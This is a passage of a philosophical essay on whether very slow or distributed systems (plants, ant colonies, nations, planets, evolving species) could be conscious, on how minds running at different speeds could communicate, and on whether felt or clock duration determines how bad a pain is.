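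Defenders of plant consciousness have other arguments. *The CBC theory and its entailments* claims that consciousness began with the first cells and that plants inherited it, and mentions that anaesthetics affect all plants. But anaesthetics can block electrical signals in cells, so they could stop a flytrap from closing whether or not it feels anything. *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* argues that a plant's growing regions are conscious. It also cites the Indian scientist J. C. Bose, who described the phloem as a plant's nerve and measured signals travelling through it at 12 to 40 centimetres a second.

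*Consciousness at sea* warns that a test based on one theory of consciousness may rule nonhuman candidates in or out before anybody has gathered evidence. Mallatt and colleagues look for flexible learning from reward and punishment, and for internal maps of the surroundings. Both are reasonable signs of consciousness in animals, but an organism could lack them and still feel something.

Some of the argument is now about history. *Plant intelligence dux* replies to an article by Kingsland and Taiz on what earlier botanists believed. In 1908 the botanist Daniel MacDougal denied that plants make choices but allowed them "the most generalised form of consciousness". Kingsland and Taiz take this phrase to mean responding to stimuli, a reading the reply calls unjustified. Whichever reading is right, MacDougal's opinion isn't evidence about what plants feel.

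Nick (2021), in *Intelligence without neurons*, blames part of the dispute on giving new meanings to everyday words. *Plant emotion revisited* proposes that plants have emotions that need not be conscious, which is far from the usual meaning of "emotion".

On present evidence, plants seem to lack a rich exchange between their parts, and speeding them up wouldn't provide one. But Mallatt and colleagues say that scientists understand electrical signalling much less well in plants than in animals. Their failure to find feedback in plants is therefore weaker evidence that it is absent than the same failure would be in a brain.

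### Ant colonies

Ant colonies have feedback. When the nest of a colony of rock ants breaks open, scouts search for a new one. The better the site a scout finds, the sooner it leads another ant there, so good sites fill up faster. Once enough ants have gathered at one site, the scouts stop leading others one at a time and begin carrying them, which is about three times as quick. Stephen Pratt and colleagues described this rule in 2002. The whole process usually takes a few hours.

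In 2003 Nigel Franks and colleagues found that ant colonies in harsh conditions moved to a new nest after fewer ants had gathered there. They chose faster but made more mistakes, as people do under time pressure. The process also resembles how a monkey's brain judges which way dots are moving. Activity favouring each answer builds up until one side reaches a threshold. If the monkey takes half a second and the colony three hours, the colony is about 20,000 times slower.

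Colonies also seem to have a memory that outlasts their members. A red harvester ant colony can live for more than 20 years, although its workers live for about one. The biologist Deborah Gordon found that older colonies respond to disturbances more consistently than young ones, even though their workers are no older. This may be because older colonies have more ants, rather than because they have learned.

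A system can weigh evidence and reach a decision without experiencing anything, as much of the human brain seems to do. Mallatt and colleagues question whether "swarm intelligence" has anything to do with consciousness, and doubt that collective consciousness exists at all. Formal theories don't settle whether a colony is conscious. Bennett's calculation excludes a colony only if its experience depends on fast events inside individual ants, and under integrated information theory a colony could be conscious only if it were more integrated than each of its ants.

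A colony's slowness matters less than how few exchanges its members make. If 200 ants each meet another ant once a minute for three hours, they have 18,000 meetings. If the 86 billion neurons in a human brain each fire about once a second, they produce about 43 billion pulses in half a second. Speeding up the colony 20,000 times would make its decision as quick as the monkey's, but it would still involve only 18,000 meetings. The two decisions are therefore similar only in outline. This difference doesn't prove that colonies feel nothing, because nobody knows how many exchanges a conscious moment needs.

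### The United States

A nation's members exchange far more information than a colony's. Schwitzgebel (2014) argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that a country may already meet the standards by which materialists judge rabbits to be conscious. Materialists believe that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised.

Schwitzgebel begins with two invented species. Sirian supersquids have brains spread among a thousand detachable tentacles, which communicate by light. Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. The antheads take about ten times as long as people to think, but they hold conversations, enjoy Shakespeare and go into politics. He thinks it would be prejudice to deny these creatures consciousness because of what they are made of or the gaps between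 their parts.

If they are conscious, then a conscious being can have separate animals as its parts. A conscious being also needn't be very intelligent, since rabbits are conscious but not very intelligent. He then argues that the United States processes information, pursues goals, responds to threats and represents itself at least as well as a rabbit does. For example, its army goes around mountains, its Census Bureau counts its people and its State Department announces its positions.

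He also estimates how much information passes between people in the United States. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. The United States had about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of what those cells receive, counting one eye per person, is communication from other people, the total is also 10¹⁴.

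This comparison favors the nation, because when a million people watch the same broadcast, their eyes receive a million copies of one message. A neuron's pulse also goes to many other neurons, but most neurons are sending different signals at the same time. Schwitzgebel accepts that a large quantity of information isn't enough for consciousness, since a huge download presumably wouldn't be conscious. He puts more weight on how the nation uses its information.

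The United States acts at very different speeds. It closed its airspace within hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001, began bombing Afghanistan 26 days later, and counts its population every ten years. Because a nation has no single speed, it is hard to say how long one of its conscious moments would last.

The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that consciousness in people depends on fast, closely synchronised activity in the brain. Schwitzgebel answers with another alien, as big as a planet, whose signals take hours where ours take milliseconds. At one hour per millisecond, an answer that takes us one second would take the alien about six weeks. He thinks it would be unjustified to deny that this alien has experience if it otherwise behaves like us. His answer counts against a minimum speed for consciousness, but consciousness could still require activity that is synchronised relative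 to the alien's own pace.

David Chalmers suggested a better objection to Schwitzgebel, though he didn't endorse it. Perhaps the nation's cleverness comes mostly from its members and only slightly from the way they interact. A mammoth steered by two intelligent creatures who sit inside its hump and talk might behave intelligently without having a mind of its own. In a brain, by contrast, no single neuron can recognise a snake, so that ability must come from how the neurons work together.

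Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's visual system may detect the snake largely by itself and then pass the information to the rest of the brain. He adds that two creatures exchanging remarks are too different from 300 million people exchanging huge amounts of information. These are fair replies to a general rule against clever parts, but Chalmers's suggestion still weakens the evidence. American analysts found Osama bin Laden using abilities we already know they have as individuals. We would expect them to succeed whether or not the nation also had experiences of its own, so their success is weak evidence that it does.

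Other critics have tried to rule out minds made of minds. The philosopher Hilary Putnam stipulated that a creature that feels pain can't have parts that feel pain separately. Ned Block replied that, under this rule, a person would lose consciousness if tiny conscious creatures took over the work of her neurons, even if she behaved exactly as before. In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), Kammerer defends a narrower rule that excludes groups whose conscious members stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016), Schwitzgebel objects that Kammerer's rule may not exclude every actual group, that it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and that it looks designed to avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

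Fred Dretske objected that what a nation represents depends on its citizens' intentions, just as what a thermometer represents depends on its users. Schwitzgebel points out that the citizens are parts of the nation, while the users are outside the thermometer. Daniel Dennett said that calling a nation conscious is more misleading than useful, because nations are so unlike people. That may be good advice about language, but it leaves open whether a nation feels anything.

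Speed could matter to a nation if only the communication between its people became faster, perhaps through direct links between brains. The people might then come to work together much more as neurons do. If everything in the United States ran a million times faster instead, the 26-day delay would shrink to about two seconds, but its people would be no more closely connected than before.

Schwitzgebel is unsure whether he has offered a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to explain why it isn't, or a reason to distrust grand theories of the mind. The second seems the most accurate. His examples show that materialists lack an agreed rule that would count rabbits and aliens as conscious but not nations, though the examples give little direct evidence that a nation has experiences.

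### Planets

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, ask whether a whole planet could be intelligent. In their sense, a planet would be intelligent if collectively acquired knowledge became part of how its systems work. The University of Rochester, where Frank works, describes the paper as a thought experiment about cognitive activity on a planetary scale. A planet could be intelligent in this sense without feeling anything.

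Frank and colleagues distinguish planets by how far life and technology regulate them. On the early Earth, microbes had little control over conditions. Later, life helped to maintain the atmosphere it depended on. Human technology now changes the whole planet, but people don't have much control over the results. Frank and colleagues describe this stage as immature.

The Earth has feedback that helps regulate its temperature. When it warms, rain and carbon dioxide break down rocks faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet. This takes hundreds of thousands of years and works to some extent even without life. The process is like a thermostat, and nobody thinks a thermostat would become conscious by being as large as a planet. The chemistry would also be no more complex if it ran in a second.

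Memory is a harder requirement for the Earth to meet. Its rocks, air and living things carry traces of its past, but there is no clear evidence that, for most of its history, it learned to regulate itself better by trial and error. Natural selection can't explain such learning in the usual way, because planets don't compete and leave offspring.

Human beings do give the planet something like an ability to learn. In 1974 chemists warned that certain gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. Knowledge collected around the world changed what happened to the atmosphere. But Chalmers's objection to the conscious nation applies here too, because chemists and diplomats supplied the intelligence.

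### Evolution as learning

In 2016 the computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argued in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that evolution learns in more than a metaphorical sense. The simplest reason is that natural selection follows the same equation as learning from evidence. For each inherited variant,

share after = share before × fitness / average fitness

where fitness is the average number of offspring. Bayes's rule for updating a belief says that, for each hypothesis,

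probability after = probability before × fit with the evidence / average fit

Suppose 1 per cent of a population has a variant that gives its carriers 10 per cent more offspring than the rest. The odds that a randomly chosen individual has the variant grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so 99 per cent of the population will have it after about 96 generations.

Watson and Szathmáry also drew on simulations of how genes switch one another on and off. If selection repeatedly favours two genes being active together, connections that make each activate the other can spread, much as neurons that often fire together strengthen their connections. In the simulations, a network of genes could store several past solutions and rebuild one from a fragment. Past selection might therefore help evolution find useful new forms more quickly.

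Royce suggested that a species, rather than each animal in it, might be the rational individual, and that one animal might be like a single word in the species' sentence. A species does have a memory in its genes and feedback from its environment, which fits his suggestion well.

Biologists can also test whether evolution's slowness keeps it from having a mind, because evolution isn't always slow. Ninety-six generations take 2,400 years in humans, if a generation is 25 years, but only 32 hours in bacteria that divide every 20 minutes. A computer can simulate that many generations in a fraction of a second. Few people who are unsure whether the evolution of whales is conscious would think that a flask of bacteria had become conscious after 32 hours.

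Someone who believes that learning is enough for consciousness could also accept that the flask is conscious. But learning in a severed spinal cord suggests that simple learning doesn't require experience, and what a population learns through evolution is spread across separate organisms. Each carries its own copy of the genes, and most affect one another only through mating, competition or their effects on shared surroundings. Faster generations would let the population learn sooner, but the copies would still be separate.

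| Candidate | Typical times | Integration | Feedback | Memory | Effect of running everything faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royce's inorganic nature | thousands to billions of years | physical contact, but no known common process | some, but no known aim | traces, with no sign of use | faster change, still no sign of an aim |
| Plant | a fraction of a second to days | limited, as far as anyone knows | some chemical loops; electrical feedback not found | learning by association unproven | visible movement, but no new connections |
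| Ant colony | hours for a decision, years for a lifetime | thousands of meetings per decision | clear | probable, but partly an effect of size | quick decisions from equally few exchanges |
| United States | seconds to decades | extensive, but loose compared with a brain | extensive | extensive, in people and records | quicker responses; only faster links between people might add integration |
| Earth | years to hundreds of thousands of years or more | through air, oceans, life and technology | clear | traces, plus human knowledge | a faster thermostat |
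| Evolving species | hours to millions of years | weak, spread among separate organisms | clear, through selection | clear, in genes | faster learning, as bacteria already show |

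## Communication between minds that run at different speeds

A uniformly slowed human being and a person living at normal speed could stand in the same room without either hearing the other speak. The slowed person would still answer a question if she were sped up, but as far as anyone knows, a plant wouldn't, even if its whole life ran a thousand times faster.

Suppose the slowed woman, Ada, runs 1,000 times slower than her visitor, Ben. Her voice would normally make the air vibrate about 200 times a second, but now it produces one vibration every five seconds, and people can't hear anything below about 20 a second. By Ada's slowed clock, Ben's voice vibrates 200,000 times a second, ten times faster than a human ear can follow.

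### A conversation from both sides

A minute of Ada's speech lasts 1,000 minutes (16 hours 40 minutes) for Ben, and a minute of his lasts 0.06 seconds for her. They can still talk if Ben has a recorder. In the exchange below, he waits for her to finish a question, plays it back a thousand times faster, thinks about it and records an answer. A machine then plays his answer to her a thousand times more slowly.

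| Step | Time for Ada | Time for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ada asks a question | 10 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Ben plays it back, thinks and records an answer | 0.14 seconds | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| The machine plays his answer to Ada | 20 seconds | 5 hours 33 minutes |
| Ada thinks it over | 3 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Ada thanks him | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Total | 34 seconds | 9 hours 29 minutes |

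For Ada this is an ordinary chat with someone who answers at once. For Ben it lasts nine and a half hours, but he is busy for less than two and a half minutes of that time. If he were well organised, he could hold about 240 such conversations at the same time.

Ben can leave a recorder running while Ada speaks and do something else. To hear his reply, Ada needs an instrument that works much faster than she does, and she needs a reason to switch it on. A slow mind might have such an instrument, since people at normal speed have cameras that can film a bullet. But if Ben just speaks to her, his 20-second answer lasts 0.02 seconds by her clock. According to *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024), the shortest moment people can distinguish in their experience typically lasts a few tens of milliseconds. Ben's answer would fit within one such moment, at a pitch Ada can't hear, so she would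 have no reason to think anybody had spoken.

Even with good machines, Ben can say far more than Ada can take in. If he recorded eight hours of talk, playing it to her at a speed she can follow would take about eleven months of his time. So he has to decide what to leave out, and she has to trust his choice.

At larger ratios, a conversation could outlast Ben's life. At a ratio of a million, a minute of Ada's speech lasts 1.9 years for Ben, and his eighty-year life would last 42 minutes for her. At a billion, she would need more than ten of his years to say one short word.

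### How long a record has to be

Ben is more likely to notice Ada than she is to notice him, but he must watch for long enough. If a conscious moment lasts 3.2 years, as it would for a mind slowed a billionfold, 300 years of observation cover about 94 moments, comparable to 9 seconds of human life. *Why does time feel the way it does?* also reports estimates of the specious present, from a few hundred milliseconds up to three seconds. At the same slowdown, three seconds would become 95 years, so 300 years of observation would cover only about three specious presents.

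If a person were slowed a billionfold, observers would see about nine seconds of her behaviour in 300 years. That would convince most of them that she had a mind if she were arguing on the telephone, but perhaps not if she were sitting on a sofa. An hour of ordinary behaviour would settle the question, but it would take 114,000 years. Events inside the brain are shorter. The waking brain's 300-millisecond response to a magnetic pulse would take nine and a half years, so observers could run about thirty tests in 300 years with a suitably slowed pulse. With very slow systems, it may be more practical to study the inside than to wait for a recognisable action.

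How long an observer has to wait also depends on how sceptical she is at the start. Suppose, with invented figures, that she puts the odds that a system has a mind at 1 to 1,000, and that every ten seconds of its own time it reacts to something in a way that is twice as likely if it has a mind. If the reactions are independent, each one doubles the odds, so ten bring her to roughly even odds. This takes 100 seconds if the system runs at human speed, 28 hours at a thousandth of that speed, 3.2 years at a millionth and 3,200 years at a billionth.

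If there are many systems of the same kind, an observer can watch them all at once. Watching a thousand forests for 3.2 years provides as much total footage as watching one forest for 3,200. But for minds that run a billion times slower than ours, each recording would cover only a tenth of a second of the subject's time, so the observer could never follow a thought from beginning to end. This method also wouldn't work for the Earth, because there is only one.

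### Looking too rarely

A long record can still mislead if its readings are too far apart. Suppose a very slow observer photographs a busy street once every 25 hours. The first picture shows the street at noon, the second at one o'clock the next afternoon, and so on. Played as a film, the pictures show a street that fills and empties over 25 days. The true rhythm takes 24 hours, and the false one comes from the difference between the two rates:

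1/24 − 1/25 = 1/600 cycles per hour

One cycle in 600 hours is one every 25 days. If the observer instead took a picture at 8:30 every morning, the film would always show rush hour. Engineers call this effect aliasing, and it also makes wagon wheels in old films seem to turn backwards.

An instrument that gathers light for the whole interval produces a different error. In 1838 Louis Daguerre photographed a busy Paris boulevard with an exposure of several minutes. The moving traffic left no mark, so the street looks almost deserted except for a man who stood still to have his boots polished. An eye that gathered light this slowly would miss most human activity in the same way.

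People looking for slow minds could make the same mistakes, because historical and geological records often have long gaps. A brain rhythm of 25 cycles a second, slowed a billionfold, takes about 1.3 years per cycle. Readings taken every ten years would show a false wave about 90 years long. Changing the interval can help expose the error, because readings every eleven years would shorten the false wave to about 34 years but leave a real 90-year wave unchanged. To detect the true rhythm, an observer needs more than two readings per cycle, or at least one every seven and a half months.

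### Playback and go-betweens

If the record is long and dense enough, changing the playback speed can bring it within the fairly narrow range of human senses. *Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 1991 experiment in which Warren and colleagues played well-known melodies at different speeds, starting partway through so that nobody could recognise them from their opening notes. The typical listener heard a tune when each note lasted between 160 and 1,280 milliseconds. With longer notes, people heard separate sounds. If Ada hummed at 0.4 seconds a note, each note would last nearly seven minutes for Ben. To hear her tune, he would need to choose a playback speed no more than a few times faster or slower than the right one.

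Like Royce, the philosopher Henri Bergson thought that our present moment is too short for us to perceive very slow changes, but he didn't regard this as a defect. According to *System 0/1/2/3* (2025), he held that being tied to one timescale helps make consciousness possible.

An observer watching a film of a forest or a glacier doesn't know in advance which playback speed is right. If she tries different speeds until something looks alive, she will probably succeed, because even frost looks purposeful when sped up. She would do better to measure how long signals take to cross the system and how long its states last, then use those measurements to choose a speed before watching.

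Speeding up a recording of a slow mind can't restore what the recorder missed, and it doesn't shorten the wait. A five-second greeting from a mind slowed a millionfold takes 58 days to arrive, however fast the listener plays it back. Communication is also one-way unless the listener can slow down a reply.

Go-betweens that run at intermediate speeds could make the waiting easier to bear. Six of them could link a person to a mind a million times slower, and each would talk only to neighbours at most eight times faster or slower. This works because seven eightfold steps cover a ratio of about two million. The slow speaker's sentence would take just as long, but the fastest listener wouldn't have to follow it syllable by syllable. The message would become less accurate with each retelling, however. If each go-between lost a tenth of the meaning, only about 53 per cent would survive all six retellings.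 The person would also find it hard to tell how much of a thoughtful answer came from the slow mind and how much from the go-betweens.

### Changing speed to talk

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed account of a society whose members run at different speeds. In it, the economist Robin Hanson tried to forecast a world of brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer copies of the patterns of signals in particular human brains. Nobody can make an em yet. Hanson assumed that ems would have human minds and could run at almost any speed, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. The typical em in his forecast is a kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times faster than a human. A milli-em runs 1,000 times slower than a human.

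Hanson expected ems to gather at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it, because minds that often talk to each other benefit from running at the same speed. Cities might divide into regions for different speeds. Faster ems would have higher status, so the standard speeds would form a class system.

Distance would matter more to fast minds. By Hanson's estimate, kilo-ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. We can reproduce this figure from the speed of light and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. A signal has to go there and back within one reaction, so

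greatest distance = speed of light × reaction time / (2 × speed relative to a human)

Two kilo-ems could talk without noticeable delay across up to 15 kilometres, and two minds a million times faster than ours across up to 15 metres. Bennett used the same reasoning about round trips to limit the size of a single mind. Slow minds can talk across greater distances, at least with one another. Two milli-ems could do so without noticeable delay across 15 million kilometres, about forty times the distance to the Moon.

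Ems that run at different speeds can talk if one of them moves to different hardware to match the other's speed. Suppose a human-speed em has a half-hour conversation with a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster. If the kilo-em slows down, it loses nearly 21 days of working time at its usual speed. If the slower em speeds up, the conversation takes only 1.8 seconds of clock time. Speeding up takes no more computing in total, because the slower em uses a thousand times as much hardware for a thousandth of the time. It would therefore make sense for the slower em to speed up, provided that fast hardware was available for two seconds.

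It isn't obvious how slow the slowest ems would be. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson expected some to live whole lifetimes while others were getting started on a single thought. Slowing an em saves computing power, but its memories take up just as much space. Suppose storing a mind costs a thousandth as much as running it at human speed. At a thousandth of human speed, storage would be half the total cost, and slowing the em further could save at most the other half.

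A slow em might also miss most of what happens. Hanson suggested that the whole em era might last only a year or two by the calendar. In two years, a milli-em would have 17.5 hours of experience, and a mind slowed a millionfold would have about a minute.

Brains and forests can't switch hardware, and a change of speed might be permanent. In *Timekeepers Symphony*, the novelist Ken Liu (2022) imagined settlers who become ambassadors to alien animals by rebuilding their bodies to live at the animals' speed. Some of the animals are so slow that each breath takes days. The settlers can't reverse the change and none of them comes back, so the people at home never learn what the ambassadors found out.

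### A conversation in fiction

In Robert Forward's novel *Dragon's Egg* (1980), humans are the slow minds. Creatures called cheela, each the size of a sesame seed, live on a neutron star, the extremely dense remains of an exploded star. They live a million times faster than the human crew orbiting above them, and a typical cheela life lasts about 40 minutes, almost exactly as long as the shortest lives von Baer imagined.

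The cheela first take the human spacecraft for a god because it hangs in the sky for generations. The humans detect the cheela only when they notice a new and very regular structure on the surface, an arena that the cheela have built for worship. The cheela moved too quickly for the crew to see, but the arena stayed in place long enough to be seen. Slow observers might generally have to detect fast minds by noticing things that outlast those minds.

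The humans then use a laser to send simple pictures. To the cheela, a signal that flashed once a second would seem to flash once every eleven and a half days. Their astronomers gradually work out that the pictures show the spacecraft and its crew, and an engineer travels to mountains directly below the ship to send an answer. By the novel's timetable, the answer arrives 69.6 minutes after the first human message. About 132 years have passed for the cheela by then, and no cheela who was alive when the first message came has lived to see the reply.

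Since the humans and the cheela can't converse, the humans send parts of their library. This suits a large speed ratio because the readers can study the material for as long as they like and don't have to wait for an answer to every question. But the senders lose the chance to correct misunderstandings. They have to guess what the readers won't know, and by the time a question reaches them, the readers may have worked out the answer or changed the subject. The correspondence, from the first human message to the last exchange, takes less than a day for the crew and nearly 2,700 years for the cheela, who end up far ahead of the humans.

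In Eric Frank Russell's story *The Waitabits* (1955), a human survey ship lands among people who live so slowly that communication is almost impossible. In Robert Forward's novel *Dragon's Egg* (1980), humans communicate with beings who live about a million times faster than they do. Neither work is evidence that such minds could exist, because the writers decided that both sides would have minds. Forward's timetable does show that communication across such a ratio can be arithmetically consistent, as long as one party is a civilisation with good records rather than an individual.

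Some writers on AI risk use the same gap in speed as a warning. In *slow motion videos as ai risk intuition pumps*, Andrew Critch asks people to imagine machines that think and act 10 million times faster than humans. To such a machine, people would look like nearly stationary plants or rocks, and a one-second remark would last 116 days. Critch had tried the comparison on about 30 people and showed slow-motion film to roughly half of them, who seemed to him to think harder about what could go wrong. Commenters replied that a hundredfold difference was more plausible, and that a fast machine would still have to wait for people and physical processes. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, humans are the fast side. They spend half a billion years studying and outwitting aliens, who experience only three days and suspect nothing. Both comparisons are about power rather than recognition.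 A machine that found people as slow as plants could still learn from their books that they had minds.

### Interpretation without conversation

Yudkowsky's story also describes an attempt to understand another mind from a record alone. Stars flicker one at a time, about once a second, in a pattern that only makes sense from Earth. Over a month and a half they deliver about 4.2 million binary digits, then stop for ten years. People notice that the digits form a grid. One theory is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and another is that it gives the rules for a computation. A second grid fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and rules out the leading versions of the computation theory.

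The scientists cannot ask anyone questions, but they can still test their ideas. They show gifted students only the first 32 rows of the grid, let them form a theory, and check whether it predicts the remaining 224. Observers of a real slow system could likewise interpret one part of a record and use that interpretation to predict a part they had not yet looked at. An interpretation invented to fit the first part would usually fail on the second.

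But the story makes the task easier than it could be. The aliens want humans to understand them and eventually try to teach them the word "rock", while no forest or planet is known to be trying to teach anyone anything. In Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, scientists study a signal from space for a long time and never understand it.

Some philosophers give reasons to think interaction matters. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "part of a rabbit" or "it's running". To narrow this down, the linguist says "gavagai" himself in other situations and sees whether the stranger agrees. Donald Davidson later argued that thoughts get their subject matter partly from creatures responding to the same objects and to one another. If he is right, we might not be able to tell from a film of a solitary thinker what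 she was thinking about.

Davidson's argument doesn't require the creatures to respond to us. Ada could talk to other people who had slowed by the same factor, and Ben could watch them point at things, misunderstand each other and try again. With a good enough recording, he might learn their language as a child picks up words from conversations between adults. Michael Ventris had far less evidence when he deciphered Linear B, a script used in Bronze Age Greece, in 1952. Its last readers had been dead for about three thousand years, but it helped that the language was an early form of Greek. Scholars still haven't deciphered Linear A, an older script from Crete, partly because the surviving texts are few and short and nobody knows what language they record.

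Interaction lets an observer choose the next piece of evidence. Someone who only watches a slow creature might wait thousands of years for a chance event that would reveal whether it remembers a vanished object. An experimenter could remove the object and see what happens. The creature wouldn't need to converse or even know that anyone is there, and experimenters could share the work over several generations. A record of passive observations may therefore be enough for interpretation, but it is likely to replace experiments only if it is very long or happens to include the right events.

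None of these methods shows directly whether the subject is conscious. Conversation doesn't either, since a slowed brain would give the same answers even if its experience had faded. So our inability to converse with the subject can't be what keeps us from knowing whether it is conscious.

Most people are confident that newborn babies and dogs are conscious, though neither can discuss it. People judge this from how babies and dogs behave and how similar their brains are to our own. No one would live long enough to hear a human brain slowed a billionfold finish a sentence, but we could reason about it in the same way if we knew what it was and accepted that slowing a brain doesn't remove experience. A being that was both very slow and unlike any animal would be much harder to judge, because neither its behaviour nor its brain would be familiar.

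Royce called nature uncommunicative rather than dead. Silence would be weak evidence against the existence of a very slow mind, because if it ran slowly enough compared with ours, we should expect to hear nothing whether or not it was there. If someone asked a question of a mind slowed a billionfold and waited fifty years for a reply, the mind would have had the equivalent of about 1.6 seconds to think of one.

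## How much a slow mind experiences and what it is worth

Suppose a woman has a toothache for one minute. In a copy of her, every process runs 525,600 times slower, so the same toothache lasts a year by the clock. If the copy is conscious, each of them feels a minute of pain. Is the copy's toothache worse?

Many people say the copy's toothache is no worse, since neither sufferer could notice any difference. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky stated this view as the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed that if the length of an experience matters in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". On the rival view, clock time counts, and the copy's toothache is 525,600 times as bad. This view has to use a clock that travels with the sufferer. Otherwise, an astronaut's headache would be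 worse just because people on Earth calculate that it lasts longer.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave examples of questions that depend on the principle, but didn't argue for it. They asked whether a sped-up prisoner's four-year sentence should last four calendar years or four felt ones. For a prisoner slowed a millionfold, four calendar years would feel like about two minutes, and four felt years would take four million calendar years. They also asked whether a fast mind's pain is more urgent than a human's. If felt duration is what counts, a slow mind's pain is less urgent. If a doctor arrives a month late to treat a mind slowed a millionfold, the mind feels only 2.6 more seconds of pain.

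*The Subjective Experience of Time*, Schukraft's 2020 review for Rethink Priorities, defends the principle by comparing duration with intensity. If two people get the same electric shock and it hurts one of them more, we care about how much it hurts rather than the voltage. Schukraft sees no reason to treat duration differently. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience*, Mogensen replies that the comparison is compatible with counting clock time. When someone touches a hot stove, what matters is how long the burning feeling lasts, not how long her hand was on the metal. But we can time the feeling with a clock. He thinks that counting felt duration instead would be like caring about how intense a pain seems rather than how intense it is, and he isn't sure that this distinction makes sense.

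### Mogensen's case against felt duration

Mogensen's main argument in *Welfare and felt duration* starts from the difficulty of saying what felt duration is. It can't be a belief about how much time has passed, because someone who is in pain for six minutes and always believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. So he takes two theories of felt duration and asks whether what each one describes could make a pain worse.

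According to the philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips, time seems to slow down when conscious thought speeds up relative to outside events. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. Mogensen finds this theory plausible, but he thinks the speed of a person's thoughts doesn't in itself affect how bad her pain is. Racing thoughts might make her panic and so intensify the pain, but the pain would then be worse because it was more intense.

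The other theory, which von Baer held and Carla Merino-Rajme has recently defended, is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it fills more of them. Mogensen asks why the number of frames should matter. If a mind's experience flowed continuously, we might have to say that it had only one frame between waking and sleeping, and so that eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second.

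He considers two ways frames might matter after all, one of which is that short frames might pick up peaks of pain that longer frames average out. Suppose, for illustration, that badness is the square of intensity. A pain that alternates evenly between 2 and 8 then has an average badness of 34, while a steady pain of 5, with the same average intensity, has a badness of 25. But this gives no reason to think that a constant pain is worse in short frames.

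Alternatively, pain might come in short bursts with unfelt gaps between them, so that a faster mind packs more bursts into each minute. If each burst lasts x and each gap lasts y, closing the gaps can make a minute of pain at most

1 + y/x

times as bad. If bursts and gaps are equally long, the limit is a factor of two, however fast the mind runs. And the pain is worse in this case only because it fills more clock time.

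Mogensen argues that when two pains last equally long by the clock, the one that feels longer isn't worse for that reason. The woman and her copy are the reverse case, because their pains feel equally long but last for different amounts of clock time. To conclude that the copy's pain is worse, we would also have to claim that clock time matters in itself. Mogensen accepts that a better theory of felt duration might answer his doubts, and offers his paper as a challenge to find one.

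*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, responds to this challenge by distinguishing two views of wellbeing. On the "container view", wellbeing is an amount of value in the universe, so a pain that fills more time adds more badness. On the "subject view", pain is bad only because it is bad for somebody, so we should ask how much pain happens to a given amount of subject. In the slowed woman's case, both the pain and the subject are spread thinly over a year. The thesis also considers the complication that if a person simply is her experiences, it is hard to measure the amount of subject separately from the amount of pain.

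### A model with no clock

The principle seems most obvious in simulations. Mogensen imagines Simone, whose nervous system contains tiny probes that record everything it does from her birth to her death. Afterwards, people use the recordings to simulate her life twice, once in less than an hour and once over decades. If both simulations are conscious, they have the same experiences in the same order, and many people conclude that their lives feel equally good or bad.

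One argument that clock time doesn't matter starts from the Turing machine, a model of computation that has no clock. If the mind is a computation of this kind, clock time seems irrelevant to what an experience is like, and so to how much it matters. Mogensen replies that this treats a gap in the model as a fact about the mind. A subway map leaves out distances, but passengers still have to travel them. Experience takes time, so a model without time is incomplete, and the omission doesn't show that time is unimportant.

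He is right about that inference, but its conclusion could still be true. In the online discussion of the working-paper version of *Welfare and felt duration*, a commenter tried to defend the conclusion without mentioning computers. The commenter described two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one twice as fast as the other, and thought that their experiences should have the same value on any plausible theory. Mogensen answered that a description of the brain that leaves out time is incomplete in the same way as a Turing machine. But he added that he wasn't offering a positive argument that the two experiences differ in value.

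Another argument is that Simone's copies couldn't tell their lives apart. Mogensen objects by imagining a mind with almost no memory and a perfectly steady pain, which lasts either one second or two. We can pair each instant t of the shorter pain with the instant 2t of the longer one, and the mind couldn't tell the paired instants apart. Yet the longer pain is surely worse, so experiences that match moment by moment needn't be equally bad.

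A believer in felt duration can agree, because in a mind running at the same speed, the two-second pain involves twice as much activity as a one-second pain. Running Simone's simulation at half speed adds no activity. So Mogensen's example defeats one argument for the principle but doesn't show that the principle is false.

### Waiting between bursts of pain

Another commenter pointed out that lowering a computer's clock speed only lengthens the wait between ticks. Many people would say that a system feels nothing during Shiller's thousand-year pause. If it also feels nothing between ticks, a longer wait shouldn't make its pain any worse.

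If that is right, then even for someone who counts clock time, the amount of pain depends on how the mind was slowed. Suppose the woman's pain comes in bursts of 50 milliseconds with gaps of 50 milliseconds. Her minute then contains 600 bursts, or 30 seconds of pain. A copy with the same 600 bursts but much longer gaps would also have 30 seconds of pain, so its toothache would be no worse than hers. In a uniformly slowed copy, the bursts would lengthen too, and would add up to half a year of pain.

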